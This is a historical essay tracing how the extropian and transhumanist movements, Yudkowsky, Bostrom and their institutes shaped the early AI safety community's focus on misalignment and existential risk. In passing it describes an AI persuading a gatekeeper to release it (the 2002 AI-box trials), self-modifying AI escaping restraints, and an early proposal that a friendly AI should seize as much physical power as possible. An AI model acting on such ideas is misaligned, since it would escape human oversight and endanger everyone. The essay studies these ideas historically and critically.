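# How techno-optimist origins shaped which AI risks the early safety community put first

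## Who were the extropians, and how did an AI safety community grow out of them?

The first organised community to worry about advanced AI took shape between about 2000 and 2014. It centred on a small American charity called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, and the online forum LessWrong. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had warned decades earlier that people might lose control of intelligent machines, but none of them set up an organisation to address the risk. The people who later did so came largely from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. Many had met through extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism that formed around the philosopher Max More from the late 1980s. They looked forward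 to superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, at first wanted to build one quickly and only later came to fear it.

Those beginnings may have affected which dangers the community worked on and which it left to others. Distinguishing four kinds of danger helps to test this.

Misalignment means an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, as when a company tells an AI agent to raise reported profits and the agent falsifies the accounts. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, as when a terrorist group gets a model to help it make a virus more contagious. Concentration of power means a small group, company or state using AI to gain control that others cannot check. For instance, a president who can replace soldiers with machines no longer depends on people who might refuse to fire on a crowd.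 Near-term harms come from systems already in use, such as a hiring program that marks women down because it learned from the records of a firm that mostly hired men.

These categories overlap. A government that tracks dissidents with face recognition does harm now and also strengthens its hold on power. Progress on one danger does not always help with the others. An AI that reliably obeys its owner solves much of the misalignment problem, but it is also what a would-be dictator needs.

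### What the extropians believed

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. According to McClellan's Observer cover story *The Tomorrow People* (1995), he was an Oxford student in the mid-1980s when he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American company that freezes the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate, and in 1988 he and another graduate student, Tom Bell, started a magazine called *Extropy*. Bell coined the word as an opposite to entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. They later formed the Extropy Institute, in 1990 according to the institute's *Support our future* (2006), though other accounts give 1992.

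More kept revising the group's creed, *The Extropian Principles*. The January 1996 version, posted for newcomers to the group's mailing list, has five headings: Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order (More, 1996). It set out a fairly definite programme. Biomedical research would bring ageing under control, and anyone who died before then could be kept in cold storage. In the longer run, a person might leave the biological body by "uploading", in which a computer or some other artificial body takes over the workings of the brain and carries on as that person. Nanotechnology (building things with molecule-sized machines), free markets and space travel would together lift the limits on resources. People would direct all this themselves, trying out drugs, devices and mental techniques on their own bodies and accepting the consequences.

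More's politics followed from that last point. He believed that if individuals have the right to take the risk, the state should not judge whether the treatment is safe, and he promised to resist anyone who used state coercion to impose such judgments. He also held that no group of experts could understand an economy well enough to control it, and that humanity was "evolving away from tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy", towards decentralized power coordinated by markets. His reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for markets without a state. It also included Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which made nanotechnology famous, and *Mind Children*, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed robots as humanity's heirs.

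The 1996 text lists AI among many technologies that would speed the transformation, and More expected humans to merge with their machines eventually. He mentioned that some extropians foresaw a Singularity, a time of change so fast that nobody can see past it. In the AI safety community, the word came to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and the rapid change expected to follow. More favoured caution with powerful technologies, but in the same sentence he refused to let it hold progress back. People who prophesied disaster annoyed him, especially environmentalists. It is therefore hard to explain the later fear of AI by extropian doctrine alone, but the doctrine did supply the conviction that minds far beyond human ones were possible, and perhaps only decades away, at a time when few academics would discuss the idea.

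Extropian politics softened over time. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) wrote that Open Society had replaced Spontaneous Order as a principle. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) restated the principles under seven headings. He supported the rule of law and accepted many kinds of open society, but ruled out theocracy and dictatorship.

### The mailing list

McClellan found that the institute had about 360 paying members, an office upstairs in More's apartment in Marina del Rey, and finances that More described as "just scraping by". Another 500 people followed the mailing list, which McClellan thought was the real meeting place. More (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, agreed with Hal Finney, a programmer who later received the first bitcoin payment, that the list started in August 1991.

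Subscribers to the extropians' mailing list sent emails to one address, a program forwarded them to everybody, and anyone on the list could answer in front of the whole group. A teenager without a degree could therefore argue with professors, provided the argument was good enough to get a reply. Another subscriber explained to Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, that only paying members could join the early list, that they could not pass messages on to outsiders, and that nobody kept an official archive. Yudkowsky, then nineteen, half-jokingly compared the loss of those messages to the burning of the library of Alexandria. The gap limits what anyone can now say about the origins of AI safety. Public archives begin in the summer of 1996, so claims about what extropians thought of AI in the five years before that have to rest on the magazine, on copies that members such as Finney happened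 to keep, or on memory.

The magazine and the conferences give some idea of who took part. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists 17 issues up to 1996, with six articles by J. Storrs Hall, who worked on nanotechnology, four by Nick Szabo, a theorist of digital money, and two by Moravec. Whitaker (1994), in *PARTY*, invited the extropians to a party on the eve of the first Extro conference, in Sunnyvale in April 1994, along with the cypherpunks, programmers who wanted strong encryption to keep governments out of private life. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the main talk at the second conference a year later, according to More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*. More was writing for prospective members, who could join for $30 a year. He listed developing artificial intelligence among the group's goals, along with longer life and moving off the planet,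 and promised articles on how markets and voluntary associations could take over the useful work of government.

Four subscribers matter most for what followed. Robin Hanson, later a well-known economist, also wrote for the magazine. McClellan ranked him first among its thinkers for his schemes for betting markets in ideas and his forecasts of a society of uploaded minds. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg were young Swedish academics, Bostrom in philosophy and Sandberg in computational neuroscience. Yudkowsky was a self-taught American. In a comment on the newsletter of Roots of Progress, a group that writes about the history of technology, More named Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants and said that most of present-day transhumanism grew from the extropians. He also credited extropians with developing AI and neural networks, which greatly overstates their role, since neural networks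 are decades older than the list. But he was right about the participants, and surviving messages show that Yudkowsky and Sandberg took part.

### Libertarians and social democrats

In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Pearce's cause was the abolition of suffering through biotechnology, which has no obvious connection with free markets. They wanted an organisation that transhumanists of any politics could join and that universities could take seriously. The extropians' invented surnames and special handshake sometimes made them hard to take seriously. James Hughes, an American sociologist who ran the association in the mid-2000s, gave its left wing a programme. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued that democratic governments should regulate enhancement technologies for safety and ensure that everyone had access to them, including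 people who could not pay.

Both wings wanted longer lives and better minds, but they disagreed about the role of the state. The extropians of 1996 thought a regulator who kept a drug off the market threatened the user's freedom, while Hughes thought the regulator protected the user from the seller. More told McClellan that the benefits would eventually trickle down to everyone, and he proposed to deal with pollution by making the air and oceans private property. Hughes did not trust markets to spread the benefits and wanted public provision from the start.

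The division was real, although the membership was mixed. *Extropy Institute Closes*, a notice in the American libertarian magazine Reason, pointed out that the institute had no formal political philosophy, although it drew many libertarian supporters. Bostrom had been on the extropian list himself, and he brought academic method to the new association more than any party programme. The institute closed in 2006, calling its mission "essentially completed". The association renamed itself Humanity+ two years later. Its website now carries More's account of the movement, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, which presents the Principles of Extropy as the first full statement of transhumanism.

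### The Singularity Institute

On 1 September 1999, Yudkowsky (1999), in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked the extropian list how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, Drexler's nanotechnology group, had started, including who founded them, where the first money came from, how they found volunteers and what their charters said. His email signature included the phrases "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity". The next day Sandberg (1999), in *Re: History of ExI and Foresight?*, replied that the Swedish transhumanist association had begun as a mailing list.

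On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists, including the extropian one, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In February he opened his own list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how startling a vision of the future a person can calmly discuss. In July he founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the extropian list, and Sabine Atkins. Its stated purpose on its tax forms was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for humanity. The institute planned to build this superintelligence itself, and at first it saw safety as a property of the AI it would design.

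Much of the early audience came from the old extropian circle. In 2002 Yudkowsky ran role-playing trials in which he played a confined AI and tried, by typed conversation alone, to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. In the second trial he persuaded David McFadzean, who had administered the extropian list in 1996. The institute also sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference in 2004 and 2005, and in 2005 it spoke about AI risk at a life-extension conference. The institute therefore dealt with both wings of transhumanism, regardless of how Yudkowsky himself voted.

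More once remarked that he and Bell had started with no money, before Silicon Valley gave millions to the groups that came after them. In the years when the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chose its problems, it lived on fairly small gifts from technology entrepreneurs and readers. According to the *Timeline*, it began accepting donations in April 2001, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and that December opened a fundraising drive in which Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who had co-founded PayPal, matched gifts up to $100,000. Thiel kept giving for years, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists his foundation among its largest supporters. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists about $1.6 million from Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype. The largest sum on that list, $15.9 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy,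 came after 2014.

### Oxford and LessWrong

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005, had quite different backers. James Martin, a computing author and entrepreneur who thought this century would decide humanity's future, funded it through the Oxford school named after him. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and a second at £1.2 million for the next two years. Up to 2016, about 60% of the institute's funding came from Martin's school, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Sandberg worked there and warns that his history is not unbiased, but these figures make it difficult to argue that transhumanist donors set the agenda at Oxford. The institute was connected to transhumanism through its staff. Bostrom was its director, Sandberg a researcher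 and Hanson a research associate.

The institute's first large project, funded by the European Union, ran from 2006 to 2008 and dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, a traditional transhumanist subject. Members had talked for years about AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. But Sandberg says AI became a main field of research around 2010, when the enhancement work was winding down and the AI chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk was growing into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and in the early years they took on some less relevant work to pay the bills.

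The Oxford and Californian groups met on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about rationality and the future that the Future of Humanity Institute started in November 2006, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. The *Timeline* credits Yudkowsky with founding it, but Sandberg, who was closer to the event, counts it among the Oxford institute's own projects. Yudkowsky's long run of essays there, known as the Sequences, became the core of LessWrong, which opened in 2009. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars*, a guide for people confused by all these organisations, explained that the Singularity Institute had found too few people who could think sensibly about advanced technology. In this account, Yudkowsky first gathered a community that cared about good reasoning, and the institute then returned to AI. The post's author, who had simply come across the institute's website in 2005, had doubted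 the need for this detour but conceded that it brought in good people.

It also brought in people who had never heard of More. By 2012 a newcomer could come to AI safety through essays on probability and cognitive bias, with no interest in cryonics. The Singularity Institute was also narrowing its focus. Since 2006 it had run the Singularity Summit, an annual conference launched with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, where speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them. Late in 2012 it moved its rationality training into a separate Center for Applied Rationality. It sold the Summit and the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a Californian school Kurzweil had helped found. Around the start of 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

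## Why did people who wanted superintelligence come to fear it?

Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that dropped the word "Singularity" from its name in 2013, thought as a teenager that nothing mattered more than reaching the singularity. He changed his mind in stages between 1996 and about 2003. In September 2008, he wrote essays for Overcoming Bias in which he tried to explain how he had gone wrong. Many of his messages and plans from the earlier years survive, so we can check his memory against them.

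### As fast as possible

In *Sites*, a post to the extropian list on 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996), then seventeen, announced two new web pages and recommended them to "all humans on the planet Earth". One was a guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology. In the other, "Staring into the Singularity", he tried to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after they arrived. He also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

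*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reconstructs the argument behind the word "interim" as Yudkowsky remembered it from 1997. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning, the argument went. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero and no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can't affect a decision. A sensible person therefore acts as if life has meaning. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to discover what that meaning is, so the best thing anyone could do was to build a mind clever enough to find out.

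He also had an answer for people who feared such a mind would wipe out humanity. He argued that either extinction was the right thing to do, which nobody had any reason to believe, or there was no right thing to do, in which case nobody could object to building the machine.

The argument works only if a mind that discovers what is right will do it. Yudkowsky later admitted that he had never noticed this assumption. He had thought of rightness as something that would motivate any mind that understood it.

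Bostrom did notice, and Yudkowsky (1998) quoted his objection in an email of 6 December and answered it point by point. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent being might recognise good and bad but not necessarily act on that knowledge. He therefore wanted the builders of a superintelligence to give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival.

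Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that the programmers might choose the wrong values, or that two of the values might conflict. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined an AI with too rigid a definition keeping people alive and screaming for trillions of years, forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. Small mistakes at the start might cancel out, or they might grow into something nobody could foresee. People who work on AI safety now use much the same argument to show why the problem is hard and urgent, but in 1998 Yudkowsky used it as a reason to leave the problem alone. He wanted to program the AI to look for correct answers and let it work out morality for itself. He wrote that making sure it would be kind to humans would be immoral, as bad as torturing children to death.

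Bostrom thought that good safeguards could make the nightmare very unlikely. For example, humans might keep the power to override the AI's other rules by democratic decision. He hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper on how to control a superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about timing. Bostrom accepted "sooner is better" as a rule of thumb, but wanted as many precautions as there was time for. Yudkowsky believed that delay always made things worse, though by varying amounts.

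Bostrom wanted the same future as Yudkowsky, including uploading, and asked how people could reach it alive. A transhumanist could therefore see the danger in 1998 without giving up any of his hopes or needing help from outside the movement.

### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build superintelligence because he expected other people to destroy the world first. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) contains many pages of software designs and fundraising ideas, but its central argument is short.

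He began by forecasting that, if nobody intervened, the world would end in a war fought with nanotechnological weapons. He thought this far more likely, and far more deadly, than "grey goo", an accident in which self-copying machines run out of control. He expected powerful organisations to develop the weapons as fast as they could, try to keep them from everybody else, and use them at once for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside those organisations tried to seize control. He argued that nanoweapons lacked the built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely. Among the discussions that had convinced him, he listed one about "nanowar" on More's extropian mailing list, although More himself had little patience with prophets of disaster.

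Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace. He put nanotechnology at about 2010 or earlier, AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040, so nanotechnology weapons would come ten years before AI. But he thought AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, whereas uploading was too far behind to catch up. He therefore concluded that the AI project should aim to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

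The project would build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human at first but able to redesign itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one, which others call an intelligence explosion. This process would end with at least one mind that had "enough power to prevent catastrophe". Yudkowsky left it to this mind to decide how to prevent a war.

It followed that people who wanted a Singularity should not quarrel over which kind. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," Yudkowsky wrote. Some transhumanists preferred the first superhuman mind to be an uploaded person, because they thought a former human might be nicer than a machine. Yudkowsky doubted that it made any difference. Even if it did, he argued, sabotaging AI projects would delay both routes and make nanowar more likely.

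He also planned for volunteers to write the core of the AI as open-source software. Companies would adopt it to find bugs in their programs, and the resulting industry would pay for further progress. He guessed that $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep going for three years. If nanotechnology came before AI, the survivors would need self-sufficient space stations and a seed AI already designed for the vastly faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. In case of nuclear war, he suggested storing knowledge about AI where it might survive, perhaps in Australia.

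The argument depended mostly on its dates, which were poorly supported. Yudkowsky started from a magazine's report that Drexler expected nanotechnology in 2015, then chose an earlier date because of recent breakthroughs and investments. He called the figures "best guesses". He also described choosing between actions by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability, but admitted that he had never done the arithmetic. Neither the weapons nor the AI had arrived by the end of 2010.

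In 1999, Yudkowsky expected people to misuse a technology other than AI against one another and kill most of the people on Earth. He saw superintelligence as the remedy. He was optimistic about AI but not about technology in general, and in 2008 he recalled having assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous.

### Friendly AI

By his own account, Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 and began as a concern about treating a donor properly. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), he recalled wondering whether some people would want an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them, even if life turned out to be meaningless. His old argument gave him an easy answer, which was that if nothing matters, neither do those people's wishes. But such people would have a motive to oppose his project and back a rival, and he hated the idea of a fight over the Singularity. He also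 thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would presumably prefer to stay alive. Yudkowsky did not want to take money from someone who might regret giving it.

He set out to design a fallback morality, for use only if superintelligences did not find their own motives through pure logic. This seemed to him like a small fix, but it required him to explain how a programmer could put values into a machine. For the first time, he could not answer that the machine would discover what was right.

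*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published in June, set out to describe the design of an AI that would benefit people and go on doing so after it had far surpassed them. Yudkowsky took his idea of caution from engineering. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's income is being cautious if they assume that few cars will cross, but the engineer who designs the bridge has to assume that many heavy lorries will. He argued that the designers of an AI should likewise assume that it might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it could hide its thoughts, that they themselves had made basic philosophical mistakes, and that they would get no second attempt.

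Yudkowsky divided the work into three parts: "content", getting particular decisions right; "acquisition", enabling the AI to learn what friendliness is; and "structure", making it want to learn. He thought structure was the part unique to Friendly AI, because a machine that wanted to get friendliness right could use its whole intelligence to correct the other two. Such an AI would treat its programmers' statements as evidence about what it should value, so it could later find and discard any that were mistaken. He had no faith in unbreakable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, because an AI that could rewrite itself would eventually get around any restraint it disliked. If it ever stopped wanting to be friendly, its builders would already have failed.

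He did propose some safeguards, provided that the AI understood and agreed with the reasons for them. One counted the improvements the AI made to itself while no programmer was watching. After 50,000 improvements, the value the AI placed on further growth would drop from +1,000 (highly desirable) to −100 (slightly undesirable), and the AI would call the programmers. After 51,000, the value would fall to −10,000, and the AI would suspend itself until they came.

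In 1998 Yudkowsky had thought it wicked to make sure that superintelligences would be kind to people, but now he was designing ways to do it. He also counted most kinds of unfriendly AI as existential risks, a term he took from Bostrom. Bostrom had listed eleven sudden ways humanity could end, in order of probability, and ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth.

But he still expected minds to be harmless unless something had made them harmful. He argued that humans abuse power because those who did so in our evolutionary past left more descendants. An AI has no such past, so he concluded that "fear of minds-in-general is unfounded" and that a Friendly AI should race to superintelligence and take as much power over the physical world as it could get. He added that this conclusion depended on power corrupting only humans. He expected the AI to find and remove its makers' prejudices,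 even from its source code. He also thought friendliness would take less than a tenth of the programming effort that the rest of the AI required, so a careful team would lose little time to a careless one.

He also still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, and his reason can be expressed as a calculation. Let n be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity, and a the chance that AI does. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, so its chance of survival is (1 − n)(1 − a). If AI comes first and goes well, it removes the danger from nanotechnology, so the chance of survival is 1 − a. With invented figures of 50% for n and 20% for a, humanity has an 80% chance of survival if AI comes first and a 40% chance if nanotechnology does. Building AI first gives the better chance however dangerous AI is, as long as hurrying does not make it more dangerous. If hurrying raised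 the risk from AI to 70%, the chance of survival would drop to 30%, and waiting would be better because it would still give 40%.

Yudkowsky had a reason to think hurrying was safe. As computers get faster, he argued, building an AI takes less skill, until eventually any good programmer can do it, perhaps even by accident. But faster computers do not make friendliness any easier to understand. The first people able to build an AI would be the cleverest, and so the most likely to make it friendly. Delay would only give less competent people time to catch up.

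### "Nature was allowed to kill me"

The break came in late 2002, as Yudkowsky remembered it, and began with a science-fiction story he never finished. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains that the story involved a physical effect that forced a chosen outcome by constraining the events leading up to it. The effect did not think, but like human intelligence and natural selection, it pushed the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an "optimization process".

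An AI of this kind has a model that predicts the outcome of each possible action, and a "utility function" that scores each outcome. It picks the actions that lead to high scores. The programmers can change the scoring without changing the model. If the score depends on the number of paperclips, the AI will use all the information in its model, including information about human ethics, to make paperclips. Yudkowsky could now see in the design of a machine the distinction Bostrom had drawn in 1998 between recognising what is good and wanting to do it.

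He then re-examined the AI he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that it would have killed everyone and turned all the matter within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and energy stores nobody would use.

A commenter using the name Roko objected that many minds, including his own, do not work by maximising a score, and that nobody had shown that self-modifying minds would come to do so. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers of this sort but thought the insight still held. He was right for the purpose of judging whether superintelligence is safe by default. A builder has reason to worry if a very capable mind can have almost any goal, even if many minds have goals too muddled to write down as a score.

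Yudkowsky also came to think differently about risk. For years he had compared his project with its rivals and with nanotechnology to see which was least bad. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realising that "I was not being graded on a curve" and that the best project in the world could still fail and kill everybody. He wrote that he had known this as a proposition, but until then had not really believed that "Nature was allowed to kill me". In terms of the sum above, he now believed that a team that did not know how to make an AI friendly would almost certainly get it wrong, and at that level of risk it makes no sense to hurry. He decided that he was not ready to write code and would not go ahead until he knew it was safe.

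Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, answered in the comments that this plan was risky too. He expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably not be the first to build one. He also thought that a theory of friendliness worked out without a concrete AI design would miss important things. Another reader replied that building AI sooner is pointless unless you know your plan leads somewhere good. Both had a point, because Yudkowsky's refusal to build an unsafe AI ensured that he would not cause the disaster himself but did nothing to stop anyone else from causing it. A harsher critic compared him to someone who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it all his life, and complained that Yudkowsky never produced anything others could test.

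### How good was his memory?

Yudkowsky warned readers that he could not bear to reread his old writing, that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years. One commenter thought most of his awakening had happened about a year earlier than he said. He was also writing lessons in how to reason, partly for other people who hoped to build AI, and a dramatic change of mind makes a better lesson than a gradual one.

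The older documents support the outline. The 1998 email shows that Yudkowsky wanted to leave morality to the machine, and the 1999 plan shows that he was in a hurry because he feared nanoweapons. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he should really call his planned AI a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process", so he had the crucial idea by May 2004. The evidence for the late 2002 date is weaker.

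Other documents don't fully match Yudkowsky's later account. He recalled in 2008 that he had formed his early strategy without thinking about Friendly AI. But Bostrom had plainly suggested the idea to him, and he had rejected it somewhat heatedly. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Ethics and Morality*, had already acknowledged "the informed criticism of my peers" on his views about ethics. He was also not quite as certain then as he later remembered. He told Bostrom that he hoped and prayed the AI would arrive at the right answers, and that he could always be wrong.

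For 2001, by contrast, he remembered being less worried than his writing suggests. He recalled regarding Friendly AI as a precaution, something "you should do just to be sure", and not knowing whether a superintelligence could really fill the universe with paperclips. Yet *Creating Friendly AI* told readers that the future of humanity was at stake. Perhaps he accepted the argument that AI was dangerous well before it changed what he did. He recalled that in 2001 the institute still planned to start coding as soon as it had enough money, and that he had answered his own new worry by repeating his old arguments against banning technology.

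### What he kept

In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to turn out well unless people meddled with its values. By about 2003 he expected it to kill everyone unless somebody first solved a hard technical problem he did not know how to solve.

He still believed that someone would build a superintelligence and that it would determine everyone else's future. In 2001 he had imagined it offering each person on Earth the chance to upload, along with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. He still thought a small group who understood the problem should build it, and in 2004 he was working out what it should aim for. He had become more sympathetic to people who feared technology, but little more confident that governments could do anything sensible about AI.

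Transhumanists had never all shared these beliefs. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds that they had several partly conflicting ideas about what would bring about the posthuman future, including individuals' freedom to remake themselves and the market's ability to use scattered knowledge. Max More had relied on both. Yudkowsky expected a single mind to play the decisive part, and he held this view while he still thought that mind would be good, so his later fear cannot explain why he held it.

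It did, however, affect how he responded to that fear. In 1999 Yudkowsky's chief worry was that people would misuse nanotechnology, and he wanted to build a superintelligence to prevent this. When he came to see the superintelligence as the greater danger, he still wanted to build one, but only if it was friendly. He needed no separate plan to stop people from misusing powerful technology, because a Friendly AI would stop them. Anyone who shared his assumptions had good reason to work on the AI's goals first.

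## How did hope for a posthuman future define the worst risks?

While Yudkowsky was coming to fear a badly built superintelligence, Bostrom was trying to work out which disasters of any kind matter most. He spoke about this in April 2001 at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute in Palo Alto. He published the argument as *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) and thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins for their comments. The journal that published it was originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

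The early safety community took its central concept from this paper. Bostrom defined that concept partly in terms of the hope for a posthuman future, so some of the community's conclusions may have depended on that hope.

### Disasters with no recovery

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they would affect, which he called scope, and by how badly they would affect each one, which he called intensity. A disaster is "endurable" if its victims can recover from it or find ways to cope. It is "terminal" if it kills them, or cripples them so badly and irreversibly that they can no longer live anything like the life they want. He gave an example for each combination:

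| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. Such a disaster would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or, in Bostrom's words, "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

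The word "permanently" in Bostrom's definition excluded disasters from which humanity could recover. He therefore classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years. He called them "extremely horrible events" that could be terminal for persecuted peoples, but humanity as a whole could eventually recover. For the same reason, he described the worst catastrophes in history, including both world wars and the Black Death, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He did count a permanent tyranny as existential, such as a world government that would use surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible.

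The word "potential" drew more on transhumanism. Bostrom distinguished four kinds of existential disaster, with names inspired by a T. S. Eliot poem. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", people live on but never become posthuman, which for Bostrom meant a society of beings with much longer lives and much greater mental and physical powers than ours. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because one selfish uploaded mind has taken over. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly evolves away from everything we value.

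A crunch might follow a collapse of civilisation, if earlier generations had already used up the easily reached coal and oil. It might also happen peacefully, if a religious or ecological movement stopped technological progress for good or the technology turned out to be too difficult. Nobody in such a world would have to be hungry or oppressed. Under Bostrom's definition, ten years of Nazi rule over the whole Earth is an endurable disaster, while a contented society that never gets beyond the technology of 2002 has suffered an existential one. Only someone who expects posthuman life to be enormously valuable would define existential disaster this way.

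Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and didn't want them to dominate anyone's thinking. Counting the failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster had more effect on which solutions he could accept. Giving up dangerous technologies would itself be a disaster if it meant never becoming posthuman, even though it is an obvious response if technology creates the greatest risks. He accepted this openly, and wrote that without technology our chances of avoiding existential risk would be "nil".

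Bostrom also considered a version of the idea that would have made speed essential. Many people alive today would like to become posthuman themselves. If a good future has to include most of them, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would die before it came. The 150,000 daily deaths would already be part of that disaster. Bostrom said this raised a deep problem about value, which he did not try to resolve.

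### Technological maturity

Eleven years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth too early, or to permanently and drastically ruin its "potential for desirable future development". He also extended the grid to cover future generations. An existential risk now had to be "crushing", meaning it would cause death or a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life, and it had to affect all or almost all generations to come.

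Where he had written of posthumanity, he now wrote of "technological maturity". A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest that anyone could feasibly achieve. Bostrom thought it would be able to settle space with self-copying probes, rebuild human biology and create superintelligent minds. His new list of existential catastrophes followed from this:

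- Human extinction, before humanity reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches it.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it in a way that wastes most of its value and that nobody can put right. In one example, machines replace people and grow immensely rich, but have no conscious experience, so there is nobody to enjoy the wealth.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them.

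The new wording depended less on transhumanism than the old. A mature civilisation has to be able to remake human beings, but it doesn't have to do so. People who had the technology and chose to stay as they were would not be stagnating, though a critic might still call their choice a flawed realisation if they had passed up most of what was valuable. Bostrom acknowledged that identifying a flawed realisation requires a judgment about what is valuable. His own judgment had not changed much, and he wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe.

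But he now had an argument for people who did not share that judgment. He reasoned that we may be badly confused about what is good and that our descendants may understand it better, so we should leave them the knowledge, power and sound values to act on whatever they discover. He compared humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Hovering would save fuel, but the rocket would eventually run out and crash, so the crew are safer if they burn fuel faster and reach space. The comparison assumes that humanity cannot safely stay near its present level of technology, an empirical claim that someone could reject whatever they thought of posthumans.

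### The price of a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins from the thought that if a technologically mature future would be so good, it seems urgent to get there. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and each year that nobody does, the lives it could have supported are lost.

Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He assumed that a civilisation could build computers around a star that performed 10⁴² operations a second (a 1 followed by 42 zeros), and that running a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. One star could then support 10²⁵ minds. Our local supercluster of galaxies has very roughly 10¹³ stars, so it could support 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each mind lived for a hundred years, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century would lose 10³⁸ lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ for each second. Bostrom also made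 an estimate for readers who doubt that software can have experiences. With ten billion biological people around each star, a second's delay would still lose around thirty trillion lives.

These figures matter most to a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being in the universe as possible and thinks an extra happy life is equally good now or a million years from now. Bostrom argued that total utilitarians should care above all about safety, even though they might conclude from the figures that speed matters most.

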